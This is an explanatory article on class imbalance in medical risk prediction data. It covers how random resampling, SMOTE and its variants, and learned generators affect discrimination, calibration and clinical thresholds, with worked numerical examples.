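# Synthetic oversampling and class balancing in medical risk data: effects on accuracy and on explanations

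## What is class imbalance in medical risk data, and why do modellers correct it?

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease or will suffer a certain event within a stated time. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to treat, test or refer, and to tell patients what to expect. Modellers build them by fitting an algorithm to the records of past patients with known outcomes. The algorithm may be logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability, or a more flexible method such as a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees.

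*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) uses ten clinical datasets. In one typical small example, the model predicts cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes from seven inputs: sex, age, a marker of inflammation, a history of heart failure, two liver enzymes and the white blood cell count. Of the 5,636 people in that dataset, 3.2% died of cardiovascular causes.

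Such a low figure is normal in medicine. The event fraction, the share of patients who have the outcome, ranged from 1.85% to 35% across the ten datasets. It is often lower still in large insurance and health-record databases. Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling on the performance of prediction*, studied 21 outcomes in four such databases, among people taking medication for depression. Across these outcomes, there were between 8.6 and 245 patients without the outcome for every patient with it, with a median of 84.

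Class imbalance means that one outcome group has more patients than the other. The smaller group, usually the patients with the disease or event, is called the minority class. Class balancing is any change to the training data, or to the weight given to each patient, that makes the two groups count equally.

### Why accuracy misleads, and what to measure instead

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients will have a heart attack in the next year. The event fraction is 1%, close to the median in the databases just described. A model that classifies every patient as low-risk is right about 9,900 of them, so its accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly, is 99%. But it is useless, because it identifies none of the 100 patients who will have a heart attack.

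A real model predicts each patient's risk, and someone then picks a threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. The table shows invented but plausible results for one such model at three thresholds, with the useless model in the top row.

| Risk threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with the event | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nobody flagged) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 99.00% |
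| 50% | 8 | 5 | 5% | 99.97% | 99.02% |
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 60% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 85 | 85% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 60 of 100 at the 10% threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 9,560 of 9,900. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by group size, so at a 1% event fraction it depends almost entirely on specificity. Choosing a threshold by accuracy would lead to 50%, where the model flags only 5 of the 100 patients with the event.

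Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who really have the event. It is 15% at the 10% threshold and about 4% at the 1% threshold. Precision is low for rare events even with a good model, because a small error rate among the 9,900 people without the event still produces many false positives.

All of these depend on the threshold, but discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients with the event above those without it, does not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Pairing each of the 100 patients who have the event with each of the 9,900 who do not gives 990,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the event got the higher predicted risk, counting ties as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average and perfect ranking scores 1. The model in the table has an AUROC of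 about 0.87, so it orders roughly 861,000 of the pairs correctly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Sixty of the 400 patients flagged at the 10% threshold had the event, so their predicted risks should average about 15%. If the predictions were well calibrated, halving them all would leave the ranking and the AUROC of 0.87 unchanged, but every predicted risk would be half what it should be. A model with excellent discrimination can therefore still give misleading probabilities.

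Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured calibration with two numbers, and both recur in the literature on balancing. They come from a regression on test patients that relates the observed outcome to the model's prediction on the log-odds scale, where a risk p becomes log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + log-odds of the predicted risk

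The constant a is the calibration intercept. It is 0 when predictions are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. If a model gave all 10,000 patients in the example a risk of 10%, the predicted odds would be 1 to 9, eleven times the true odds of 1 to 99, and the intercept would be log(1/11), or about −2.4. The calibration slope is the coefficient that multiplies the predicted log-odds in a second regression. A slope of 1 is ideal, below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 means they are too close to the average.

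The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for none. Lower is better, but a low score can mislead when events are rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the event, a model that gives every patient a risk of 1% scores 0.0099, even though it does not distinguish between them. If the event fraction is 20%, a model that gives every patient a risk of 20% scores 0.16. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, therefore advise comparing Brier scores only between models developed at the same event fraction.

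### A threshold is a statement about costs

Suppose treating a patient who would have had the event does good B, and treating a patient who would not does harm H. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worth it when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H. The break-even risk t therefore satisfies t / (1 − t) = H / B, so choosing a treatment threshold amounts to choosing the ratio of harm to benefit.

A risk threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A threshold of 50% implies that an unnecessary treatment is exactly as bad as a missed one. That may be reasonable for some decisions, but surely not for whether to send a woman with a suspicious ovarian tumour to a specialist. The threshold has to come from clinical judgement about the treatment, because it can't be derived from the data.

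Net benefit uses the same ratio to score a model's decisions. With N patients, it is

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (t / (1 − t)) × (false positives / N)

At the 10% threshold the example model has 60 true positives and 340 false positives. Each false positive is weighted one ninth as much as a true positive, so the net benefit is 60 − 37.8 = 22.2 per 10,000 patients, or 0.0022. This is equivalent to finding 22 patients with the event and treating nobody unnecessarily. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has a net benefit of 100 − 1,100 = −1,000 per 10,000. A model that does not beat both of these policies at a given threshold has no clinical use there, however high its AUROC.

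### The case for balancing

The argument for balancing usually begins with the 50% threshold, the default for turning a probability into a yes or no. At that threshold, a model trained on rare events flags almost nobody, like the example model with its eight patients. The same thing happens in real data at much milder imbalance. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian or neighbouring tumour was malignant, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 50% threshold, the model had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of 31%, so it missed more than two thirds of the cancers.

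Many machine-learning researchers read results like this as a failure of learning. Most algorithms learn by reducing an error summed over all patients, and at a 1% event fraction 99 of every 100 patients have no event. An algorithm can therefore reach a low total error while performing poorly on the minority class. He and Garcia's 2009 survey of learning from imbalanced data described classifiers with close to 100% accuracy on the majority class and 0–10% on the minority. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a review protocol by Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues (2025), starts from the premise that imbalance systematically reduces the sensitivity and fairness of medical models. Researchers who see imbalance as the cause of the problem therefore try to correct it by changing the class proportions in the training data.

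Modellers have four common ways to do that, and the 10,000 patients show how different they are:

- Random undersampling deletes majority-class patients at random until the groups are equal, which here leaves 100 patients with the event and 100 without, and throws away 9,800 records.
- Random oversampling duplicates minority-class patients at random until there are 9,900 of them, so that each real patient with the event appears about 99 times.
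- SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, adds 9,800 artificial patients with the event, each on the line between two similar real ones.
- Class weights leave the records alone and make errors on the minority class count for more, in this case 99 times as much as errors on the majority.

The choice of correction method depends partly on whether modellers are willing to use artificial data. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, studied 325 cardiac surgery patients, 8% of whom (about 26 people) died within 30 days. They rejected SMOTE because they did not want artificial patient profiles in so small a dataset. Instead, they gave each class a weight of 1 divided by twice its share of the patients, or 6.25 for a death and 0.54 for a survival, and tuned the classification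 threshold rather than leaving it at 50%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that the usual argument mistakes a measurement problem for a learning problem. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events and 50% is a poor threshold, so they recommend changing both. Within its limits, the example supports them. The same model flagged eight patients at a 50% threshold and found 60 of the 100 events at 10%. Few patients had a predicted risk above 50% because few had a true risk that high, and a model that predicted otherwise would have been wrong.

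A stronger argument for correcting imbalance is that it makes the model's predictions worse, and moving the threshold does not answer this. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (2025) repeats a common view that machine-learning methods trained on imbalanced data tend to underestimate the probabilities of the minority class. Low predicted risks are correct for a rare event, but it would be a defect if they were lower than the observed event rate, or if the model ranked patients worse than the same algorithm could have done when trained on balanced data. Either fault would show up in the calibration or AUROC of a model tested on patients in their natural proportions, so experiments can settle the claim.

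Modellers probably also balance data partly because rare outcomes leave them with few events in absolute terms, which makes models unstable. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found a median of 137 people with the outcome and 150 candidate predictor terms per model. Balancing makes the groups equal in size but cannot add observed events, so after oversampling the example still has 100 people who had heart attacks.

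### How common balancing is

Estimates of how often modellers correct class imbalance vary by field and by how fully papers describe their methods. Yang, Kors and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*, reviewed 579 models built from electronic health records. Reported use of balancing rose from 7% of the models published in 2009–2014 to 13% of those published in 2015–2019. Seyedsalehi and colleagues counted balancing in 41 of the 167 self-harm and suicide models (25%), which came from studies up to November 2021.

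*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, covers 90 studies of preterm birth, stillbirth and babies small for their gestational age, published up to January 2026. Seventeen studies used undersampling, 17 used SMOTE, and smaller numbers used oversampling or class weights. Another 36 did not report whether or how they handled imbalance, so the true share that corrected for it could be considerably higher.

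Few of these modellers checked the predicted risks. Balanced training data contain a much higher proportion of events than the clinic will, and a modeller can correct for this afterwards by recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's outputs to match observed event rates. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only one of the 41 balanced models had been recalibrated. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reports four cancer studies that resampled their data, none of which examined calibration or recalibrated. Calibration often goes unreported for other machine-learning models too. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, found no calibration measure for 494 of 522 models from 2018 and 2019. Most papers report an AUROC, which measures how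 well a model ranks patients, but few let readers judge whether its predicted probabilities are accurate.

Many papers now also explain their models with feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Of the 90 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review, 23 used one such method, SHAP. Papers often use both balancing and explanation. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a Vietnamese study with a death rate of 9.3%, applied SMOTE and class weights together. The researchers warned in the methods section that combining corrections can distort predicted probabilities, and they planned to compare the combination with a single correction and with none.

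## How are artificial patients generated for a rare outcome?

Undersampling, duplication and class weights all use the records of real people, whereas SMOTE creates synthetic ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced the method in *SMOTE* (2002) because duplicating minority records had done little for the models of the time. They explained this using decision trees, the models they mostly worked with, which classify by dividing the data into boxes. If the data contain 50 copies of one patient, a tree can draw a tiny box around that single point, label it "event" and label everything nearby "no event". A new patient who is similar but not identical then falls outside the box. SMOTE spreads the extra records over the space between real patients, so the tree has to draw a larger box, which may also include patients who were not in the training data. On a mammography dataset with 260 calcifications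 among 11,183 samples, heavy duplication produced much larger trees than SMOTE did, and those trees recognised fewer of the calcifications.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited the 2002 SMOTE paper by November 2026. In its random sample of 289 papers that apply resampling to a practical problem, medicine was the largest field, and 190 papers used the original algorithm rather than one of its many variants, so the details of the 2002 procedure still matter.

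### The SMOTE procedure

The modeller chooses how many artificial patients to create per real one, and how many neighbours, k, to consider. Chawla and colleagues used k = 5. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take a patient from the minority class.
2. Measure the distance from this patient to every other minority patient, and keep the k nearest. The distance is Euclidean: square the difference on each feature, add up the squares and take the root.
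3. Pick one of those k neighbours at random.
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
5. Create a new patient with the event, whose value on each feature is the original patient's value plus u times the difference between the neighbour's value and the original's.

At u = 0 the new patient is a copy of the original, at u = 1 it is a copy of the neighbour, and for values in between it is a point on the straight line between them. No step uses the patients without the event, so a new patient can fall among them.

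In the running example, balancing takes 98 artificial patients for each of the 100 real ones. Each real patient has five neighbours, so the artificial patients lie on at most 500 lines, with about 20 on each. Chawla and colleagues never created more than five artificial patients per real one, and they evened out the groups further by deleting majority records.

### An impossible patient

Suppose patients A and B both had heart attacks, B is one of A's nearest neighbours, and the algorithm draws u = 0.5.

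| | Age | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Diabetes (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 62 | 150 | 1 |
| Patient B | 70 | 138 | 0 |
| Artificial patient | 66 | 144 | 0.5 |

The age and blood pressure are believable, but the fractional diabetes value is not, because a patient either has the diagnosis or doesn't. The same problem occurs whenever two patients differ on a yes/no feature, unless u is exactly 0 or 1. Only artificial patients have these fractions, and every artificial patient has the event, so a flexible model can learn that a diabetes value strictly between 0 and 1 predicts a heart attack. That rule is useless in a clinic, where no such value occurs. Rounding removes the fraction by giving the new patient the diagnosis of whichever real patient is closer.

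Yes/no features also cause a problem in step 2. The squared distance between A and B is 64 for age, 144 for blood pressure and 1 for diabetes, so diabetes has almost no effect on which patients count as neighbours. Recording blood pressure in kilopascals would cut its contribution from 144 to about 2.6 and could produce quite different neighbours. Modellers usually avoid this by first dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

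Interpolation errors can be harder to spot in categories with more than two values. Qureshi, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explainable Precision Nephrology*, built a kidney disease model from the records of 382 people in Pakistan. They converted nominal attributes to number codes and balanced the classes by interpolation. They acknowledged that such codes can imply an order that does not exist, and reported that results were consistent across algorithms. But interpolating halfway between codes 1 and 3 gives code 2, a valid category that neither original patient had, so checking for fractions would not reveal the error.

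Purely numerical records can also be inconsistent, because interpolation preserves sums and differences between features but not ratios or squares. For example, a patient of 1.60 m and 60 kg has a body mass index of 23.4, and one of 1.80 m and 100 kg has an index of 30.9. The artificial patient halfway between them has a recorded index of 27.2, but the interpolated height and weight imply 27.7.

To handle categories, Chawla and colleagues proposed SMOTE-NC (for "nominal" and "continuous") in the same paper. When two patients differ on a category, the algorithm adds a fixed penalty to their squared distance. The penalty is the square of the median standard deviation of the continuous features in the minority class. If the standard deviations are 10 years for age and 20 mmHg for blood pressure, the median is 15 and the penalty is 225. The squared distance between A and B becomes 64 + 144 +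 225 = 433, and diabetes now accounts for over half of it. SMOTE-NC still interpolates age and blood pressure, but gives the new patient the diabetes status that most of the k neighbours have.

This rules out half-diagnoses, but it gives every artificial patient made from A the same diabetes status and makes less common conditions rarer. If 20% of the real heart attack patients had a condition and the five neighbours were drawn at random, a majority of the five would have it only 6% of the time. Real neighbours resemble one another, and the penalty makes them more alike, so the true figure would lie between 6% and 20%. Chawla and colleagues tried SMOTE-NC on a single dataset, where it did worse than plain undersampling.

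SMOTE-N, a variant for data made up entirely of categories, gives the artificial patient the most common value of each feature among a real patient and that patient's neighbours. For example, a record A-B-C-D-E with neighbours A-F-C-G-N and H-B-C-D-N yields A-B-C-D-N, a combination that none of the three had. The original SMOTE paper outlined this variant but did not test it.

### What interpolation does to the mean and the spread

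Write X for the original patient's value on some feature, R for the partner's, and S for the artificial patient's:

S = (1 − u)X + uR

Suppose first that the partner is a random member of the minority class, independent of the original patient, so that X and R have the same mean μ and variance σ². Interpolation then leaves the average unchanged, because u averages one half and the mean of S is ½μ + ½μ = μ.

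The variance does change. For a fixed u it is [(1 − u)² + u²]σ². For u uniform between 0 and 1, u² and (1 − u)² each average 1/3, so

variance of S = (1/3 + 1/3)σ² = (2/3)σ²

The artificial patients are too similar to one another, because an average of two people tends to be less extreme than either person. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg among real patients with the event, the standard deviation is about 16 mmHg among the artificial ones. When 1% of patients have the event, 98 of every 99 event records are artificial after balancing, so the event group has about 67% of its original variance. When 20% have the event, three in four event records are artificial, and the group has 75% of its original variance.

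Real neighbours are not random partners. If X and R have correlation ρ, the variance gains a term 2u(1 − u)ρσ², which averages ρσ²/3, and the result is

variance of S = (2/3 + ρ/3)σ²

A correlation of 0.7 between neighbours would leave 90% of the variance, and identical neighbours would leave all of it.

Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, proved that synthetic patients have two-thirds of the variance of the real patients with the outcome if neighbours are uncorrelated. Their simulations showed that this assumption holds for data with very many features, such as gene expression measurements, but fails for data with few, where neighbours are positively correlated. With thousands of genes, a patient's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than a random patient, because any two patients differ on so many genes. With the seven inputs of a clinical model,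 the synthetic patients probably lose much less than a third of the variance. Even a smaller loss matters, because a feature's coefficient depends partly on its spread within each outcome group.

The text and pseudocode in the original paper by Chawla and colleagues differ on where to place the new patient. The text puts the new patient on the line between two real ones, which requires one u for all features. The pseudocode draws a separate u for each feature, so the new patient can fall anywhere in the box that has the two real ones at opposite corners. If real patients are paired at random, each feature's variance is two thirds of the original in both versions. With a shared u, the covariance between two features is also two thirds of the original, so their correlation is unchanged. With separate draws, the covariance is one half of the original, because E[(1 − u)(1 − v) + uv] = ½ for independent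 u and v, and the correlation shrinks by a quarter. A correlation of 0.8 between systolic and diastolic pressure would become 0.6. Blagus and Lusa used a single u for all features.

They also described two side effects. One arises because artificial patients lie closer to the centre of the data than real ones. When the outcome groups do not differ, the expected squared distance from a new patient is 2σ² per feature to a real patient and (1 + 2/3)σ² to an artificial one. This gap grows in proportion to the number of features, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 300 features and no difference between the groups, the nearest neighbour of every test sample was artificial, so a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour would predict the event for everyone.

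SMOTE also distorts significance tests. In the running example, the balanced data contain 9,900 patients with the event instead of 100, and their values vary too little. A test on these data would therefore overstate the precision of the group's average blood pressure about twelvefold. Blagus and Lusa warn that p-values computed after SMOTE are too small, though the ranking of features by a t-test hardly changes.

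Sakho and colleagues (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that SMOTE places almost no artificial patients near the edge of the range that the minority class covers, so the oldest patients or those with the highest blood pressure are underrepresented. A larger k produces more varied patients but makes this worse. With the usual k = 5 and a large sample, the underrepresented edge is thin, but neighbours are so close together that SMOTE does little more than copy existing patients.

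*Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) reports a more favourable result. As the number of real patients grows, the distribution of the artificial patients approaches the true one, and it does so fastest with k = 1. The two findings are compatible because in a huge sample the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the original patient. The artificial patient is then almost a duplicate, and duplicates drawn from a huge sample do have the right distribution. The result gives little reassurance to people with only 100 events, who are the most likely to use SMOTE.

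### Variants that move the new patients

Intharah and colleagues sorted 36 variants by how they decide which patients to start from, how many new patients to generate from each, which neighbour to pair each one with, where to place the new point, what to delete afterwards, and whether to generate patients once or repeatedly during training.

Borderline-SMOTE uses only borderline minority patients as starting points. A patient is borderline if at least half, but not all, of their nearest neighbours from both outcome groups are free of the event. If all of them are, the algorithm treats the patient as noise and skips them. ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) varies the number of artificial patients generated from each starting point, in proportion to the share of its neighbours without the event. A patient with four such neighbours out of five gets four times as many artificial patients as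 a patient with one.

ADASYN creates the most artificial patients around a patient who had the event but whose nearest neighbours are all event-free, while Borderline-SMOTE creates none there. Such patients are common when the outcome is rare. If 2% of people with a certain profile have a heart attack, there is an 82% chance that the ten nearest neighbours of a heart attack patient with that profile are all event-free. Neither rule seems justified, because some heart attacks happen to people at low risk.

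The cleaning hybrids run SMOTE and then delete records to make the boundary between the outcome groups cleaner. SMOTE-Tomek removes pairs of patients from opposite groups who are each other's nearest neighbour. SMOTE-ENN (edited nearest neighbours) removes any patient whose three nearest neighbours mostly have the other outcome. In medical data the groups usually overlap because patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes. Once artificial patients have filled the overlap, the deleted records can include many real people who stayed healthy despite a high-risk profile. A model learns from these records that the risk for such profiles is well below 100%.

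### Generators that learn a distribution

SMOTE and its variants create artificial patients by combining small groups of real ones. Other methods fit a statistical model to all the patients at once and draw new records from it. Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues (2026) review the main model-based methods in *K-IPO*.

A Gaussian copula models the distribution of each feature separately, then models the correlations between features. It converts every value to its rank and the rank to a score on the normal curve, so an age higher than 60% of the others becomes 0.25. It estimates the correlations between these scores, draws new sets of scores with the same correlations, and converts them back into ages and blood pressures. The method reproduces each feature's distribution well if there are enough patients to estimate it. But 20 features have 190 pairwise correlations, which is a lot to estimate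 from 100 patients. Tyrovolas and colleagues also note that copulas can miss curved relationships and interactions among several features.

CTGAN is a generative adversarial network for tables. One neural network turns random numbers into patient records while another learns to tell these from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. CTGAN also adds special handling for numerical features whose distributions have several peaks, and trains on rare categories more often than they occur in the data. TVAE, introduced in the same study, uses an autoencoder. It compresses each record into a few numbers, learns to rebuild the record from them, and creates new patients by feeding random numbers into the part that rebuilds records. TabDDPM is a diffusion model, trained by adding noise to real records in many small steps while a network learns to undo each step. To create a patient,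 the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than there are patients with a rare outcome. If trained on only 100 records, it may reproduce some of them almost exactly, or learn only a blurred version of the group. One workaround is to train it on all 10,000 patients, with the outcome as an extra column, and then generate only records with the event. The network can then also learn from the 9,900 patients without the event, for example how age relates to blood pressure. This helps the generator, provided the relationship is the same in people who have heart attacks. The benefit to the risk model is less clear, since it could have used those 9,900 records directly.

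None of these methods guarantees that the patients it generates could exist. Tyrovolas and colleagues cite earlier work in which generators of tabular data failed to preserve logical dependencies between features. For example, a generator that has learned roughly how often each sex and each diagnosis occurs can still produce a man with a complicated pregnancy.

Borisov and colleagues (2023) later fine-tuned a language model on table rows written as text, such as "age is 62, blood pressure is 150, diabetes is yes", and had it write new rows. Of the generators described here, this is the only one that can bring in much information from outside the dataset, because the model has already trained on a large amount of other text, probably including medical writing. That could help when real cases are few, but it could also mislead. If the language model gives most of its artificial stroke patients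 high blood pressure because medical texts link the two, a risk model trained on them will learn to use high blood pressure as a predictor of stroke, whether or not the two are linked in the hospital's own patients. The modeller cannot easily tell which parts of a record come from the hospital's data and which come from the other text.

Intharah and colleagues found 561 papers that propose a learned generator for oversampling, 13 from before 2018 and 418 from 2023 onwards. They found no study that used strong algorithms to compare these generators with both SMOTE and no resampling on many datasets and also checked calibration.

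### What the new records can add

Apart from language models, every method described here uses only the training data and random numbers, so its output cannot contain more information about the disease than the training data did. Each generator adds an assumption. SMOTE assumes that people whose features lie between those of two patients with the event would also have it, and a Gaussian copula assumes that correlations capture how features are related.

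SMOTE assumes that a patient whose features lie between those of two patients with the outcome would also have it. Taken literally, this is false for most clinical outcomes. Between two 65-year-olds who had heart attacks, for example, there are usually many similar people who did not. The assumption can still be useful if it is roughly true, since it can stop a model from fitting the quirks of a few patients, as Chawla and colleagues argued.

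Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, worked out how the number of real patients limits SMOTE. They bounded the difference between a model's average error on artificial patients and its average error on the whole population of patients with the event. With a very large number of artificial patients, n real ones and d features, the bound shrinks roughly like

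1/√n + (k/n)^(1/d)

The number of artificial patients no longer appears in the formula, so creating more of them cannot push the bound below this level. For 100 real patients, k = 5 and seven features, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.65. With 1,000 real patients they are 0.03 and 0.47. The formula omits constants and gives only an upper limit, so the trend is more informative than the values. The trend suggests that the second term, which comes from interpolating between neighbours, falls slowly as the number of real patients grows, and more slowly still with more features.

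Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, try to measure the distortion that artificial patients introduce and subtract it. There are too few minority patients to measure it on, so they use the majority. They take a subset of majority patients about as large as the minority class, generate artificial majority patients from it, and compare the model's average error on these with its average error on the remaining real majority patients. They then use the difference to correct for the distortion in the minority class. This works if the generator distorts both groups to a similar degree, which is hard to check with few minority patients.

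Artificial patients are sometimes generated from very few real ones. *Impact of Nature of Medical Data on Machine and Deep Learning* (Gholampour, 2024) used data on 1,102 people aged over 78, of whom 8.3% belonged to the stroke group. Ten algorithms, some with class weights, found fewer than 5% of the strokes, with an AUROC below 0.57. Gholampour then used SMOTE to create 62 artificial stroke patients from 20 real ones, so three quarters of the stroke patients in that part of the data were artificial. Sensitivity rose to 88%. Gholampour questioned the clinical validity of SMOTE, doubting that 62 patients made from 20 could represent the variety of real stroke patients. The paper places the 20 patients in the test group, which suggests that the model was tested partly on artificial patients. If so, the 88% is weak evidence of how well the model detects real strokes.

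Duplication would also produce 62 artificial patients from 20 real ones, so the ratio is not a problem in itself. The AUROC before balancing is more informative. Age, sex, glucose, body mass index and the other five features separated these stroke patients from everyone else only slightly better than chance, and interpolating between patients adds no new measurements. Six of the nine features were categories, such as smoking and type of work, so plain interpolation would also have produced many impossible patients. And if one stroke patient in 20 has some important characteristic, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 real patients has it, and then none of the 62 artificial ones will either.

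## What does balancing do to a predicted risk?

A model fitted to balanced data learns the inflated event rate in those data, so it predicts risks that are too high. When modellers balance by random undersampling or oversampling, they can calculate the size of this error with Bayes' rule.

In the running example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a heart attack. Consider 1,000 of them who share the same measurements and have a true risk of 5%, so that 50 have a heart attack and 950 do not. Random undersampling keeps all 50 but only one in 99 of the others, or about 9.6 people, so the event rate in this group becomes 50 out of 59.6, or 84%. Random oversampling keeps all 950 and turns the 50 into 4,950, so the event rate becomes 4,950 out of 5,900, which is also 84%.

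Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derived the general rule. They assume that the chance of keeping a patient depends only on the outcome, and not on age, blood pressure or any other feature. If p is a patient's true risk and β is the share of event-free patients that the modeller keeps, then

balanced risk = p / (p + β(1 − p))

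In odds, the same rule is a multiplication:

balanced odds = (1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Equal groups require β = π/(1 − π), where π is the event fraction, so balancing multiplies every patient's predicted odds by (1 − π)/π. This factor is 99 when the event fraction is 1% and 4 when it is 20%. If the modeller only raises the event fraction to q, short of equal groups, the factor is [(1 − π)/π] × [q/(1 − q)].

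| True risk | Risk after balancing, event fraction 1% | Risk after balancing, event fraction 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 4% |
| 5% | 84% | 17% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% |
| 20% | 96% | 50% |

Suppose a doctor treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds 10%. If the event fraction is 1% and the doctor uses the balanced model, they will treat everyone whose true risk exceeds about 0.11%. The doctor meant to accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, but is now accepting up to 891.

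After balancing, a 50% threshold is equivalent to a threshold at the event fraction on the original risk scale. A perfectly fitted balanced model would therefore flag the same people at 50% as the original model flags at 1%. In the running example, that is 2,000 patients, including 85 of the 100 with the event, compared with 8 patients flagged at 50% before balancing. Sensitivity does rise, but only because the effective threshold is lower, and the event fraction sets that threshold without any clinical judgement about harm and benefit.

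Changing the class proportions can be a legitimate way to build costs into a model. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) proves how to choose the share of event-free records so that a standard classifier makes the best decisions for given costs. For a 10% treatment threshold, the odds should rise by a factor of 9, so the modeller would keep one in nine of the event-free patients, which is 1,100 people rather than 100.

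Real models follow the rule closely. In the ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the training event fraction was 19.2%, so the rule predicts a calibration intercept of about −1.4 after balancing. They measured intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50.

### Why the order of patients barely changes

Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number leaves the patients in the same order, so a model that learned the balanced risks perfectly would have the same AUROC as one that learned the true risks. Real models learn from limited samples, and undersampling makes the sample smaller, so the estimates become noisier and some pairs of patients change order.

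Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out an effect in the other direction. Balancing stretches the differences between low risks and squeezes the differences between high ones. At a 1% event fraction, true risks of 0.5% and 1% become 33% and 50%, while true risks of 20% and 30% become 96.1% and 97.7%. Wider gaps are harder to get in the wrong order. By their calculation, undersampling improves the ranking of patients with risks near p when the stretch outweighs the extra noise:

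β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(variance of estimates after undersampling / variance before)

They tested this on simulated data with 5% events, using 1,000 training sets of 1,000 records each. The inequality held for 89% of the test points, mostly those with low risk. For that 89%, balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true risk from 0.30 to 0.75. For the other 11%, the correlation rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

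Balancing can therefore help a ranking, at least for some classifiers, but the argument does not carry over to logistic regression. The errors in logistic regression arise on the log-odds scale, where balancing adds the same constant for everyone and leaves the gaps unchanged. On the probability scale, balancing stretches the noise exactly as much as the gaps, and data are lost as well, so the inequality never holds. Tree methods lie somewhere in between because class proportions influence where a tree splits the data, though Elkan argued that changing the proportions has little effect on the classifiers that standard decision-tree methods produce.

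### In logistic regression, only the intercept moves

A logistic regression for the running example could take this form:

log-odds of the event = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × blood pressure + …

Multiplying the odds by 99 adds log 99, or about 4.6, to every patient's log-odds. The intercept b₀ can absorb this whole shift, so the coefficients for age and blood pressure stay the same apart from sampling noise.

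Epidemiologists have depended on this result for decades. A case-control study recruits people who have a disease and a sample of people who do not, often in equal numbers, because following a whole population until enough people fall ill would take too long. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that fitting an ordinary logistic regression to such data, as if everyone had been followed forwards in time, still gives valid odds ratios and large-sample variances. Random undersampling is in effect a case-control study of records the modeller already has.

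King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to political science, where the rare event was war. Their data had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They showed that researchers could collect every war and a small sample of the peaceful pairs, then correct the intercept:

corrected b₀ = fitted b₀ − log[((1 − π)/π) × (q/(1 − q))]

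This could save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. They advise rarely collecting more than two to five event-free cases per event if the two cost about the same to collect, and as many as possible if event-free cases cost nothing.

A case-control study avoids the cost of collecting data on every event-free patient. A hospital already has those records in its database, so discarding them saves little and still reduces precision. For weak predictors, the variance of a coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/(number of patients with events) + 1/(number without). With 100 events, cutting 9,900 event-free patients to 100 therefore makes standard errors about 40% larger, while keeping 500 would make them only 9% larger.

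The intercept result assumes that the model has the right form. Suppose the log-odds rise along a curve with age and the modeller fits a straight line. No single slope fits every age, so balancing also changes the slope by giving high-risk patients more influence. King and Zeng note that correcting the intercept is then slightly less reliable than weighting each record to restore the population's proportions.

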